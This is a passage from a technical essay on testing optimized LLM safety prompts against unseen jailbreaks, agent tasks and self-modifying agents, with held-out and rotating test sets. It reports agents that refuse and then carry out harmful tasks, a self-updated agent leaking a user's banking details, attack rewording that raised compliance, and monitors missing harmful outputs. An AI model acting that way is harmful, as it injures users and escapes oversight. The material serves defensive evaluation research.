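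The version with one fixed embedding is closer to an ordinary system prompt, because its content does not change with the request. Obidov and colleagues trained it on the same data as the adaptive version and inserted it at the same layer. On three of the five models, its average attack success rate was higher than with no defence. The undefended percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of successes among 230 prompts, so they may come from another sample, and small differences from them mean little. The fixed and adaptive versions faced the same number of attacks, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them. On OpenChat, the fixed version let through 79.3% of attacks and the adaptive one 1.0%.

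This does not necessarily mean that the fixed embedding overfitted. A single vector may be unable to produce refusals for some requests and useful answers for others, even on the training data. Separate results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks would help distinguish the two explanations, but Obidov and colleagues give only the average for the fixed version. The success of the adaptive version also does not show that a text prompt found by GEPA would transfer equally well, because the small network can respond differently to every request and has access to internal information that a system prompt's author cannot use.

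### Leaving out one attack at a time

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* provides another kind of transfer test. It uses a small language model to rewrite users' requests. The small model first learns to recover the original harmful request from a disguised version, and is then trained by reinforcement learning based on how the main model responds to its rewrites.

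For each test, the researchers left the attack under evaluation out of this training and used only the others. They then ran the attack against the defended model, where the attack program could revise its requests after a refusal. In one condition, the rewriting model stayed frozen. In the other, it continued to learn from requests that the main model refused. The averages over the tested attacks, according to the classifier Llama Guard, were:

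| Main model | No defence | Frozen rewriter | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The frozen version is the cleaner test of transfer to a new attack style. It helped considerably but still let through about half the attacks. The version that kept learning did better because it could learn from the attack during the test, so the attack was no longer unseen. The training attacks may also have resembled the one left out, since several use a language model to revise requests. The paper calls the defence's effect on entirely new attacks uncertain.

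Learning during an attack creates its own risk of overfitting, because the defence receives a long run of very similar requests. To limit this, the method reduces the part of each update that points in the same direction as recent updates to 1% of its size and keeps the rest. Removing this step raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component did.

The same experiments included Defensive Prompt Patch, a defence that searches for prompt text that makes a model refuse more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is more like an ordinary optimized safety prompt than the rewriting model is. On Llama 3, it lowered the average attack success rate from 94% to 68%, but the defended rate ranged from 48% to 82% across attack styles. This comparison also comes from researchers with a competing defence.

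### New models with the same 99 attacks

A defence can transfer to new models without being tested against new attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied how to reuse defences across 82 models from 24 providers. To reduce the amount of optimization needed, they proposed optimizing defences for only a few representative models. Each remaining model then uses the defence optimized for the representative whose answers to a set of test requests are most similar to its own.

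This choice worked 4.1% better than using a defence from a model by the same provider (p = 0.004), and three representatives were enough to cover the population. But the researchers optimized and evaluated the defences on the same 99 attacks. The results are therefore evidence about transfer between models, but they cannot show how well a defence would handle a new attack, especially one in a different style.

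If all 99 attacks shared a feature that real attackers could easily avoid, a defence that relied on this feature might transfer well to all 82 models and still fail in use. This problem is more likely to inflate the absolute reduction in attack success than to distort the comparison between the two ways of choosing a defence, because both methods benefit from the familiar attacks. A researcher could estimate the inflation by selecting defences on some attack styles and evaluating them on the rest.

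### A stricter prompt on a separate set

A prompt can also do better on new requests by making the model more reluctant to answer anything. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents a handwritten system prompt for five sensitive areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. The prompt instructs the model to combine a refusal with a supportive response and a referral to professional help. On 500 held-out requests from these areas, Qwen 3.5 27B's average score for refusal quality rose from 71.9 out of 100 with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" to 92.0 with the handwritten prompt.

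On XSTest, which also contains requests outside these areas, the prompt raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised the rate for safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%.

A standard calculation from signal detection theory separates better judgment from greater reluctance. It converts each refusal rate into a position on a normal distribution, *z*, and measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones by

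$$d' = z(\text{refusal of unsafe requests}) - z(\text{refusal of safe requests})$$

Here *d′* rises only from about 1.34 to 1.50, so most of the change comes from greater reluctance, which matches the earlier finding about system prompts. No optimizer chose this prompt, so the result is not evidence that a search overfitted. But a test on unseen attacks needs to include safe requests for the same reason the search does.

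### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed list of unseen attacks is suitable for measuring the shift gap because it tests the seed and optimized prompts against the same attacks, and other researchers can repeat the comparison. The test is limited, however, because its result is an average over attacks that somebody has already written, while a real attacker can look for the ones that work.

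An adaptive attacker develops attacks in response to the defence, often by sending a request, examining the answer and trying again. This search is much like the developer's, but with the opposite goal. Automated search can be very effective for attackers. In one case, it raised the mean danger score of Qwen 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.79.

As with repeated rewordings, a low average success rate can still pose a substantial risk if an attacker makes many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and learning from failures would raise this figure. The 1% result for GPT-5.4 is very good for a fixed test, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

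The experiments in this section differ in how much the attacker could adapt. Obidov and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model's weights, but they reported results only on set numbers of prompts and did not report a new attack search against the finished defence. Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attack search access to the defended prompt's format, so the attack could adapt somewhat before the test. In the online-learning experiments, the attack programs adapted to the defended model during the test.

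An adaptive attack can be weaker than the attack it was adapted from. With the handwritten seed suffix, Pulipaka and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded less often than the original on both GPT-5.4 (93.2% against 96.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (6.6% against 21.0%). A low success rate could therefore mean that the defence is good or that the attack search did badly on that model. Running several attack searches and reporting how many attempts each one made would make the result easier to interpret.

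To compare the seed prompt and the optimized prompt fairly, the developer should let the attacker adapt to each one separately, with the same number of attempts. The seed has an unfair advantage if the attacker adapts only to the optimized prompt. If the attacker adapts only to the seed, the optimized prompt may look safer because the attacker is unfamiliar with it, and that advantage could disappear once attackers have had time to adapt.

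## From refusing in chat to refusing as an agent

A harmful request can also be a task instead of a question. In an agentic variant, the model has tools, such as a browser or an email account, and can carry out the harm itself. Models can refuse less reliably in this setting, even when the request is plain and uses no attack style. If an optimizer tested candidate prompts only on chat requests, its scores would not reflect this.

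### One aim as a question and as a task

Suppose the company's support assistant can search customer records, open files and send email. One harmful request in the suite asks it to write a letter, supposedly from a bank, demanding an urgent fee. The agentic variant asks it to open a file that already contains such a letter, find every customer with an unpaid order, fill in their names and send the letters.

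The invented rule from the earlier search, "Never write a letter that claims to come from a bank", closely fits the chat request. In the agent task, the assistant writes almost nothing, so the rule helps only if the model extends it from writing to sending. Opening a file, searching records and filling in names are ordinary office work, and the harm comes from combining them and sending the result. When the assistant decides whether to send, pages of customer records may separate that decision from the safety rule in the system prompt.

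Scoring also becomes harder, because the software may run the model again after it refuses:

| What the assistant does | Check for refusal phrases | Check of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and uses no tool | Refused | No harm |
| Opens the file and finds the customers, then declines | Refused | Preparation only |
| Declines, then sends the letters at the next step | Refused | Harm |
| Sends the letters without comment | Not refused | Harm |
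| Tries to send the letters, but the email tool returns an error | Not refused | Failed attempt |

A phrase check would wrongly count a run as safe if the agent apologized and then sent the letters. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that refused several times in a row and then began the task. A small chance of giving in at each step can add up over a long task, as it can over an attacker's repeated attempts.

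A late refusal can also prevent more harm in agentic tasks than in chat. A chat model that stops partway through a harmful answer may already have given away the information, but an agent that stops before sending the letters has prevented most of the harm.

### Three collections of agent tasks

Kumar and colleagues' BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for a model that operates a web browser, each paired with a chat request for the same harm. In 47 tasks, the agent has to produce harmful text and usually post or email it. In the other 53, the harmful behavior is a series of clicks and page visits, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. Most tasks run on imitation websites. Depending on the task, the test software checks the text the agent typed, counts particular actions, or gives the list of actions to a judge model. An attempt counts as a safety failure even if it doesn't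 succeed.

Of the 100 tasks, 35 come from HarmBench. A developer whose suite uses HarmBench could therefore test some of the same harmful goals both in chat and as agent tasks, which helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of new topics.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to harassment, expanded to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, often in a particular order. The score gives partial credit for harmful steps, such as calling the right tool with the right recipient, and a separate judge decides whether the agent refused. Each task also has a harmless version on the same topic. For example, the harmless version of a task about ordering a forged passport asks the agent to report a lost passport.

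The harmless twins help distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one. Gemini 1.0 Pro had a harm score of only 7.4%, but when it did not refuse, it scored 29.3% on harmful tasks and 39.7% on their twins. An optimized prompt that made an agent worse at using tools would also lower its harm score.

Agent-SafetyBench is broader, with 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. Its eight risk categories include leaking sensitive information and spreading unsafe information. The cases also test whether the agent recognizes risks, so an agent's failure rate is not simply 100% minus its refusal rate.

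### Results from 2024 and since

Kumar and colleagues compared models from 2024 as chatbots and as browser agents. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% of the tasks as an agent. The gap was much smaller for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which attempted 11% and 10% of the agent tasks. When people reworded the tasks that the agents had refused, the total share that OpenAI's o1-preview agent attempted rose from 13% to 63%.

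Andriushchenko and colleagues found smaller differences when they rewrote some of their tasks as chat requests that needed no tools:

| Model | Refused as agent tasks | Refused as chat requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 44 tasks, although the paper mentions 76. If 44 is right, the difference for each Claude model is only three tasks. Under an attack, Claude 3 Haiku even refused less often in chat (72.7%) than as an agent (90.9%). The requests were similar but not identical across the two formats, so wording may explain some of the differences.

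*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists similar results. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. Saha and colleagues found that placing a model in a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

These comparisons do not show how large the gap is for current models. More recent studies have tested newer models as agents, but without paired chat requests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of BrowserART's tasks before gaining any experience. GPT-4o carried out 37%, half the rate that Kumar and colleagues had found. The two studies ran GPT-4o in different agent software, which probably accounts for some of this difference. Developers should therefore measure refusal in the agent software they will use.

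### Long context and missing agent training

Kumar and colleagues also tested long context and tool access separately as possible explanations. They placed about 25,000 tokens of web page code before each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably less safe. Giving the models tools without a full browser environment also made little difference. They suggest that safety training included too few agent tasks. However, their long-context test measured refusals learned in training, so a safety rule in the system prompt could still lose influence as records and tool outputs accumulate.

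A general safety rule can make agents refuse harmful tasks much more often. Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short handwritten instruction to the prompt, telling the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to give this rule priority. The refusal rate on harmful agent tasks rose from 48.9% to 82.6% for GPT-4o, from 85.2% to 95.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 1.1% to 32.7% for Mistral Large 2. The comparison did not include harmless tasks, so part of the increase may be a general reluctance to act. The results still show that poor agent safety need not come from overfitting, and that prompt text can partly repair it. An optimized prompt with narrow rules about chat requests might miss much of this improvement.

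### Experience from harmless tasks

An agent can also become less safe after its developer has tested it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep notes on past tasks and read the most relevant ones before a new task. The model's weights do not change, but the notes become part of its prompt.

They used two existing methods. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks and then stops learning. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons from successes and failures as the agent works. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on imitation websites or in a simulated household. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on BrowserART, the 657 web cases of Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous household tasks from SafeAgentBench. With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rates before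 and after were:

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Average of all seven models | 47.1% → 59.0% | 48.8% → 52.2% | 22.5% → 30.2% |

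The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the changes are small, such as six tasks out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Even so, most of the failures after learning reflect a weakness the agents already had. On BrowserART, they carried out nearly half of the harmful tasks before they had any experience.

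ReasoningBank had a similar effect, and Zhao and colleagues used it to test whether the longer prompt was the cause. They removed the notes and expanded the ordinary instructions to the same length. On BrowserART, the average rate for five models was 41.2% before learning, 53.4% with the notes and 42.6% with the expanded instructions. The content of the notes therefore seems to matter much more than their length. However, the added text included clarifications and constraints that might have made the agents more careful, so the control is not entirely neutral.

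Three annotators looked at cases where an agent had behaved safely without the notes and unsafely with them. In most, the notes taught the agent how to carry out a procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, but not when to refuse. In 18% to 39% of the SafeAgentBench cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, those agents had been safe only because they could not complete the task.

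Zhao and colleagues also let agents gather experience from harmful tasks. Notes about refusing these tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Notes about carrying out the harmful tasks made the agents less safe.

This loss is not overfitting to a safety suite, because no suite guided what these agents wrote down. But a suite of chat requests could also fail to detect it. If an agent reads its notes only when it carries out tasks, its refusal rate in chat could stay at 99% while its actions become less safe.

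### How SEABench chose its tests

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. The agent is a personal assistant with 89 files about a fictional user. In each of 48 sequences, it works through five ordinary tasks and may update itself in response to feedback. It then takes five safety tests with updating switched off. A paired agent that never updates takes the same tests. Each test has a safe solution, so the agent should complete the task while withholding private details or asking for permission, rather than simply refuse.

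One agent running on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent rule to include full insurance identifiers in all benefits paperwork. In a later test, it was asked to tell a friend that the user might be late for dinner and to include insurance and banking details. It disclosed those details, while the paired agent did not.

The sequences produced 720 tests across three models. The agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of them (43.9%), and the paired agents failed none. They also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. The self-updated agents' failure rate ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Kimi K2.5.

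The zero follows largely from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate safety tests, ran each once on the agent that never updates, and kept five that it completed safely. They then used TextGrad to revise each test up to five times, looking for versions on which the updated agent failed, the paired agent stayed safe, and a judge model attributed the failure to an earlier update.

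The program works like a prompt search in reverse, optimizing the tests against an agent instead of the agent against the tests. Its result is also subject to the luck of picking the best of many candidates. Across all the versions that the search produced, the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the paired agents in 833 (24.3%). At a 24.3% failure rate, the paired agents would have failed about 175 of 720 unselected tests, not zero.

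A rough calculation shows how much selection could contribute. Only the updated agent failed on 514 of the versions, and only the paired agent failed on 242. If neither agent were really safer, each would be expected to fail alone on the average of these two numbers, which is 11% of versions. With six independent versions per test, the chance of finding at least one on which only the updated agent failed would be

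$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^6 \approx 0.50$$

Selection alone could produce a figure as high as 43.9%, even with no difference in safety. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because versions of one test resemble each other and the judge also had to connect the failure to an update. But because of selection, the contrast between 316 and zero cannot measure how much safety the agents lost.

The difference of 7.9 points over all versions is a better estimate, but it is also biased by the search, which started from tests the paired agent had already passed and revised them to make the updated agent fail. The very small p-values that Das and colleagues report do not correct for this bias, though they do caution that the trajectories they found may not be representative. They could estimate the size of the loss by running both agents several times on new tests chosen without using either agent's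 results.

The updates are still useful evidence of how safety can be lost. Rules beginning with "always" in an instruction file often overrode earlier safety rules. One agent wrote a travel tool that hid booking references only if the caller asked it to. Changes to tools led to the highest failure rate, 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning also stopped only 54.8% of harmful outputs after changes to tools, compared with about 90% after changes to instructions or memory.

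### Telling the causes apart

An agent with an optimized prompt might do badly on harmful tasks because the new safety rules fit only chat requests, because it has changed its own instructions or notes, or because the underlying model was never very safe as an agent. To separate these causes, a developer can use the same set of fresh harmful aims as chat requests and as agent tasks, and compare the seed prompt with the optimized one, both with and without experience from ordinary work. In the following invented results, a chat request counts as safe if the model refuses, and a task counts as safe if the agent takes no harmful action:

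| Setup | Chat requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, no experience | 95% | 70% |
| Optimized prompt, no experience | 97% | 70% |
| Seed prompt, with experience | 95% | 62% |
| Optimized prompt, with experience | 97% | 62% |

The seed prompt already scores 25 points lower on agent tasks than in chat, so most of the gap existed before optimization. Optimization adds 2 points in chat and none on agent tasks, which suggests that the new rules fit only chat requests. Experience lowers the agent score by 8 points with either prompt. The optimizer therefore accounts for only 2 of the 35 points between the 97% in chat and the final 62% on agent tasks, though a developer who compared only those two scores might blame it for the whole gap.

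The test would also need harmless tasks that closely match the harmful ones, to show whether a prompt or a set of notes merely makes the agent more reluctant or less competent. Each setup should run several times, because small differences early in a task can lead to very different actions later.

None of the four main studies here measures the effect of self-modification on both chat and agent tasks. Kumar and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues compared chat with agent tasks, but without an optimized prompt or accumulated experience. Zhao and colleagues and Das and colleagues measured the effect of self-modification, but only on agent tasks. The search that produced the GEPA suffix for assistants with memory used agent tasks from the beginning, so it cannot show how well a prompt optimized on chat requests would transfer to agent tasks.

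## Held-out safety splits and rotating test sets

To measure the reuse gap or the shift gap, a developer needs harmful requests that had no part in the search. Developers usually set some aside before the search starts, as a held-out split. These requests become less useful if they closely resemble the ones in the search, or if the developer checks results on them too often. A developer who optimizes prompts regularly will therefore eventually need new ones.

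### Three sets of requests

A careful design divides the safety items into three sets:

| Set | What the optimizer receives | What the developer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | Requests, replies, scores and comments | Writing and comparing candidates |
| Finalist set | Nothing | Choosing among a few finished prompts |
| Sealed set | Nothing | Measuring the chosen prompt and the seed prompt once |

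GEPA's feedback and selection sets are both part of the search set, because the search loop uses scores from both. The finalist set has to be outside this loop. For example, the developer could run the search three times with different random seeds and score the winning prompt from each run on the finalist set.

That choice again favours the luckiest prompt, though less than a choice among fifty would. If all three prompts have a true refusal rate of 95%, the best score on 200 independent requests will be a little over one percentage point too high on average. The sealed set avoids this bias because no earlier choice depended on it. A developer with only one finalist can skip the finalist set and add its requests to the sealed set.

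The developer scores the sealed set once, testing both the chosen prompt and the seed on it and then applying a promotion rule written down beforehand. If the prompt fails and the developer revises it and tries again, the sealed set starts to act as a selection set. One retry does little harm, but twenty would bring back much of the original overfitting problem. An opened sealed set can serve as the finalist set for the next search and later as a search set, provided a new sealed set replaces it.

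The sealed set also needs to be large. Suppose the optimized prompt fixes a share *f* of all requests and breaks a share *b*. The measured gain on *n* unrelated requests then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f + b - (f - b)^2}{n}}$$

If the prompt fixes the responses to 3% of requests and breaks the responses to 1%, the true gain is 2 percentage points. With 200 requests, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the measured gain could easily be zero. The developer would need about 780 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold. Even if the model refuses all of 50 sealed requests, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

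### What to hold out

A random split gives the search set and the sealed set the same mix of requests, so it measures the reuse gap. To measure the shift gap, the developer has to hold out something whole:

| Held out | Example | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | A quarter of the requests in every category | Fitting to individual requests |
| A kind of intent | Every request about impersonation | Rules that cover only the harms in the search set |
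| A source | Requests from a different team or collection | Dependence on one source's wording and topics |
| An attack style | Every request hidden in a document | Rules that fit only familiar attacks |
| An agent setting | Tasks for an assistant with an email tool | Rules that fit only chat |

Holding out a source is the easiest of these splits to arrange, but its results are the hardest to interpret because two sources can differ in topic, wording and difficulty at once. For attack styles and agent settings, the developer can keep the harmful aims the same and change only the presentation, as BrowserART does with its paired chat requests. Each test still needs the seed prompt as a baseline.

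Few developers can run 780 requests for every row, so they must prioritize. For a support assistant that can send email, agent tasks probably matter more than a second chat collection. Developers can also run several searches, leaving out a different attack style each time, much as the online-learning experiments did with their attacks. This shows how well the search procedure handles unfamiliar styles. The final search can then use every style, but the developer has no direct measurement of how the resulting prompt handles a new one.

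### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

Suppose the company's 200 requests consist of 40 groups of five near-duplicates, and the developer holds out 50 requests at random. The chance that a given held-out request has at least one near-duplicate in the search set is

$$1 - \frac{49 \cdot 48 \cdot 47 \cdot 46}{199 \cdot 198 \cdot 197 \cdot 196} \approx 0.997$$

Almost every held-out request therefore has a close variant that the optimizer may have used. If the search adds a narrow rule about letters from a bank, the rule will probably also work on the similar held-out request. The held-out score then rises with the search score, and the reuse gap looks close to zero even though the prompt is overfitted to individual requests.

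The developer should group near-duplicate requests first and then assign each whole group to a single set. Near-duplicates are common in public collections, and Golchin and Wetter found many in AdvBench. An embedding model can find most of them, but the developer should also keep each paraphrase family together, because an indirect rewording can look very different from the original. If request A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one group. Groups that are too large are safer than groups that are too small, because wrongly merging two requests does little harm, while wrongly separating them creates a leak between sets.

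Grouping does not make the near-duplicates worth as much as unrelated requests. If a model complies with one wording, it is more likely to comply with the others. With groups of *m* requests and a correlation of *ρ* between outcomes within a group, the variance of the refusal rate increases by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5 = 3$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests are therefore as informative as 200 / 3 ≈ 67 unrelated ones, and the standard error of a 95% refusal rate rises from 1.5 to 2.7 points. If all five requests in a group always had the same outcome, the 200 requests would be as informative as 40 unrelated ones, one per group.

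A sealed set of ten such groups, with 50 requests in total, would have an effective size of only about 17. One harmful aim that succeeds in every wording would lower the refusal rate by 10 points. Adding wordings of the same aims helps to measure the all-refused score, but adding new aims does more to make the average precise. The developer has to estimate the correlation, and ten failures from the seed prompt are too few for a good estimate. Counting groups instead of requests gives a cautious lower limit on the effective size.

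### A research agent tested on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of grouping to a GEPA search in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on whether the links work and the sources support the claims, but a wrong answer sets it to 0. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its two system prompts.

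Lumer and colleagues put all questions about the same source article in the same set. GEPA could read 24 training tasks on 12 topics and used another 24 tasks on 12 other topics for validation. After the search, they scored the seed prompts and the winning prompts on 500 tasks about 254 further topics:

| | Tasks | Topics | Seed | Optimized | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 24 | 12 | 0.672 | 0.874 | +0.202 |
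| Held-out | 500 | 254 | 0.702 | 0.781 | +0.079 |

The optimized prompts were better on new topics, but the validation gain was more than two and a half times the held-out gain. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain is 0.051 to 0.107 if the 500 tasks are treated as independent, but there are about two tasks per topic. If gains on the same topic had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 0.045 to 0.113, still clearly above zero.

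Memorization probably doesn't explain the larger validation gain, even though nearly half of the words in the winning prompts were in sections that listed training questions with their answers and source links. The validation questions were about other topics, so these answers could hardly have helped with them. Lumer and colleagues also tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, where the list should have helped most, and the gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

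They conclude that the main cause was selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. The search compared six rewritten versions with the seed on only 24 tasks. Their reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 for the gain on a single task, and so a standard error of about 0.065 for the average over 24 tasks. The excess of 0.123 is just under two standard errors, which is not surprising for the best of six versions. The seed also scored 0.030 lower on validation than on the held-out tasks by chance, which accounts for about a quarter of the excess.

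Two more searches with different random choices gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Validation gains exceeded these by 0.160 and 0.034, so the held-out improvement was fairly consistent but the gap was not. Lumer and colleagues recommend treating this gap as a warning sign rather than a precise measure of overfitting.

Memorization could raise scores more in a safety suite than it could for the research agent. Both versions of the agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly, so a list of answers could correct few errors. In a safety suite, a prompt can turn a failure into a success just by naming the request. In Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay experiment, which was closer to this case, the model did much better on test items that the optimizer had used as feedback.

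The study's procedure is a good model, but its split measures only part of the shift gap because all 548 tasks came from the same news collection and required the same kind of report. A similar safety test would use new harmful aims from a familiar source, so it could not measure how well the prompt works against a new attack style or in an agent task.

Lumer and colleagues also removed the memorized answers from the winning prompts and kept only the general rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the seed prompt scored 0.684, the shortened version 0.731 and the full version 0.767. The difference between the last two may be due to chance. A developer who finds test items in an optimized safety prompt could make the same comparison before promoting it, and might find that a shorter prompt works about as well.

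### How held-out information leaks into a search

A split can fail even if the optimizer never has direct access to the held-out file. The most common cause is probably a developer who reads the failed requests after a disappointing result and writes a rule for them. Those requests and their whole groups then belong in the search set.

Judges' reasons can leak the same information less obviously. A comment that a reply "helped to impersonate a tax office" reveals what the request was about without quoting it. Such comments are useful on the search set. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the separate scores and reasons with a single number, the average held-out change went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, though each figure comes from only two searches. The developer should keep comments for the search set but not store comments from the other two sets anywhere the optimizer can retrieve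 them.

No split can detect overfitting to the judge. If the optimizer learns which phrases raise the judge's scores, and the same judge scores the sealed set, the sealed score will be too high as well. To check for this, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 held-out tasks with a model from a different company. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original ones. This is evidence against inflation by the original judges, but 12 tasks is a very small sample.

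Disclosing a test's categories can also weaken it, much as the task descriptions in Gallego's experiment revealed a held-out setting. An optimizer given the categories can write a rule for each, so the sealed set can no longer measure how the prompt handles undisclosed kinds of harm.

Earlier searches can contaminate the sealed set, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the company makes a new random split every month and starts each search from the previous winner. Some requests that the optimizer used in January will be in the sealed set in February, and the February seed may contain rules about them. The seed's refusal rate on the sealed set will then be too high, so the new search will seem to have improved the prompt less than it did. The final rate will also be too high. The company can avoid this by permanently assigning each group of requests to one set.

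The same language model may write both the safety rules and the held-out rewordings. It could use similar phrases in both, which would make its rewordings easier to refuse than those of a real user. Rewordings by people, or at least by a model from a different developer, make a better test. Testing a model through a commercial interface also sends the held-out requests to the provider, which may keep a record of them.

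### Writing and calibrating new items

A rotating test set replaces some of its items on a schedule. Someone has to write the new items, remove faulty ones, check the difficulty of the rest, and eventually retire them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that automates most of this work for tests of safety, privacy, factual accuracy and excessive refusal.

For the safety tests, a language model receives reports of real incidents from a public database and writes related harmful requests. Each request must then pass three checks: that it belongs to the subject of the test, that the source supports its label as harmful, and that it is well written. The system also removes near-duplicates. Two people reviewed 200 safety items, and agreement on the labels was 93.5%. Automatic checks alone may not be enough, because human reviewers found faults in about 10% of a set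 of model-written reading questions mentioned in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

To calibrate difficulty, SSP-Bench runs each new request on three small models from different developers. If they refuse nearly everything, the system prompts for harder requests, and if they refuse very little, it prompts for easier ones. SSP-Bench then uses a larger group of models to help choose the final set. It scores how well each request separates these models as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that handle the request safely. The score is highest when half of them do, and zero when every model refuses, because such a request cannot help rank them.

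A test set with many requests that some models refuse and others answer suits a leaderboard better than a promotion decision, because the refusal rate on it is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary harmful requests. A developer also wants to know if a new prompt causes a model to answer a request that every model now refuses, so a rotating safety suite should keep some of these easy requests.

The choice of models for calibration also matters. If the company kept only new requests that its seed prompt had failed, the seed's low score would be partly bad luck, and almost any other prompt would look like an improvement. The safety tests in SEABench had the opposite bias because Das and colleagues kept those the paired agent had passed. Deniz and colleagues avoid such bias by calibrating with one group of models and testing another.

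### Whether independently generated sets agree

Rotation is useful only if two versions of a test lead to similar conclusions. Deniz and colleagues ran their whole system three times and ranked the same models on each resulting set. They compared the rankings with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For safety, the average was about 0.93, which means that two sets agreed on the order of about 97% of the pairs on average.

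Such a high value is less impressive because the models were easy to tell apart, with safety scores ranging from 51.7% to 99.4%. A seed prompt and an optimized prompt may differ by only two points, so two sets that give similar results for the models could easily rank the prompts differently. All three sets also came from the same system and the same incident database, so they could share the same weaknesses.

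A developer who tracks refusal over several months needs comparable scores, not only comparable rankings. Deniz and colleagues tested this by replacing the calibration models with three stronger ones, which refused 76.8% of the requests instead of 58.6%. The average refusal rate of the tested models changed by only 0.1 points. However, both groups of calibration models rated the same 1,626 items, so the two safety sets may have shared many requests. The evidence is better for factual questions, where the two sets shared no questions and had almost the same average difficulty (0.261 and 0.262).

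The new safety set agreed much less with existing fixed tests. The models' ranking by average score on nine fixed tests had almost no relationship to their ranking on the new set (*τ* = −0.016). But only seven of the nine tests measured refusal. The other two measured whether the model's output contained harmful language, and a model that frequently refuses gives little content to check. With the seven refusal tests alone, *τ* rose to 0.670.

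Changing the mix of categories in a rotating suite could cause a similar problem. If the January version has mostly fraud requests and the July version has mostly requests about self-harm, a change in the overall rate may have nothing to do with the prompt. The developer can avoid this by keeping each category's share constant and reporting results separately for each category.

The models' scores also spanned only 14.1 points on the fixed tests, compared with 47.7 on the new set. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. Models with similarly high scores on an old suite can therefore differ widely on a harder one. Llama's drop does not show that it had memorized the old tests, because the new set favours requests that some models fail.

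### Making new items from old ones

Changing existing requests takes less work than writing new ones. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that accept both text and images. It can reword the text, edit or regenerate the image, or move information between the two. A checking step is meant to preserve the meaning.

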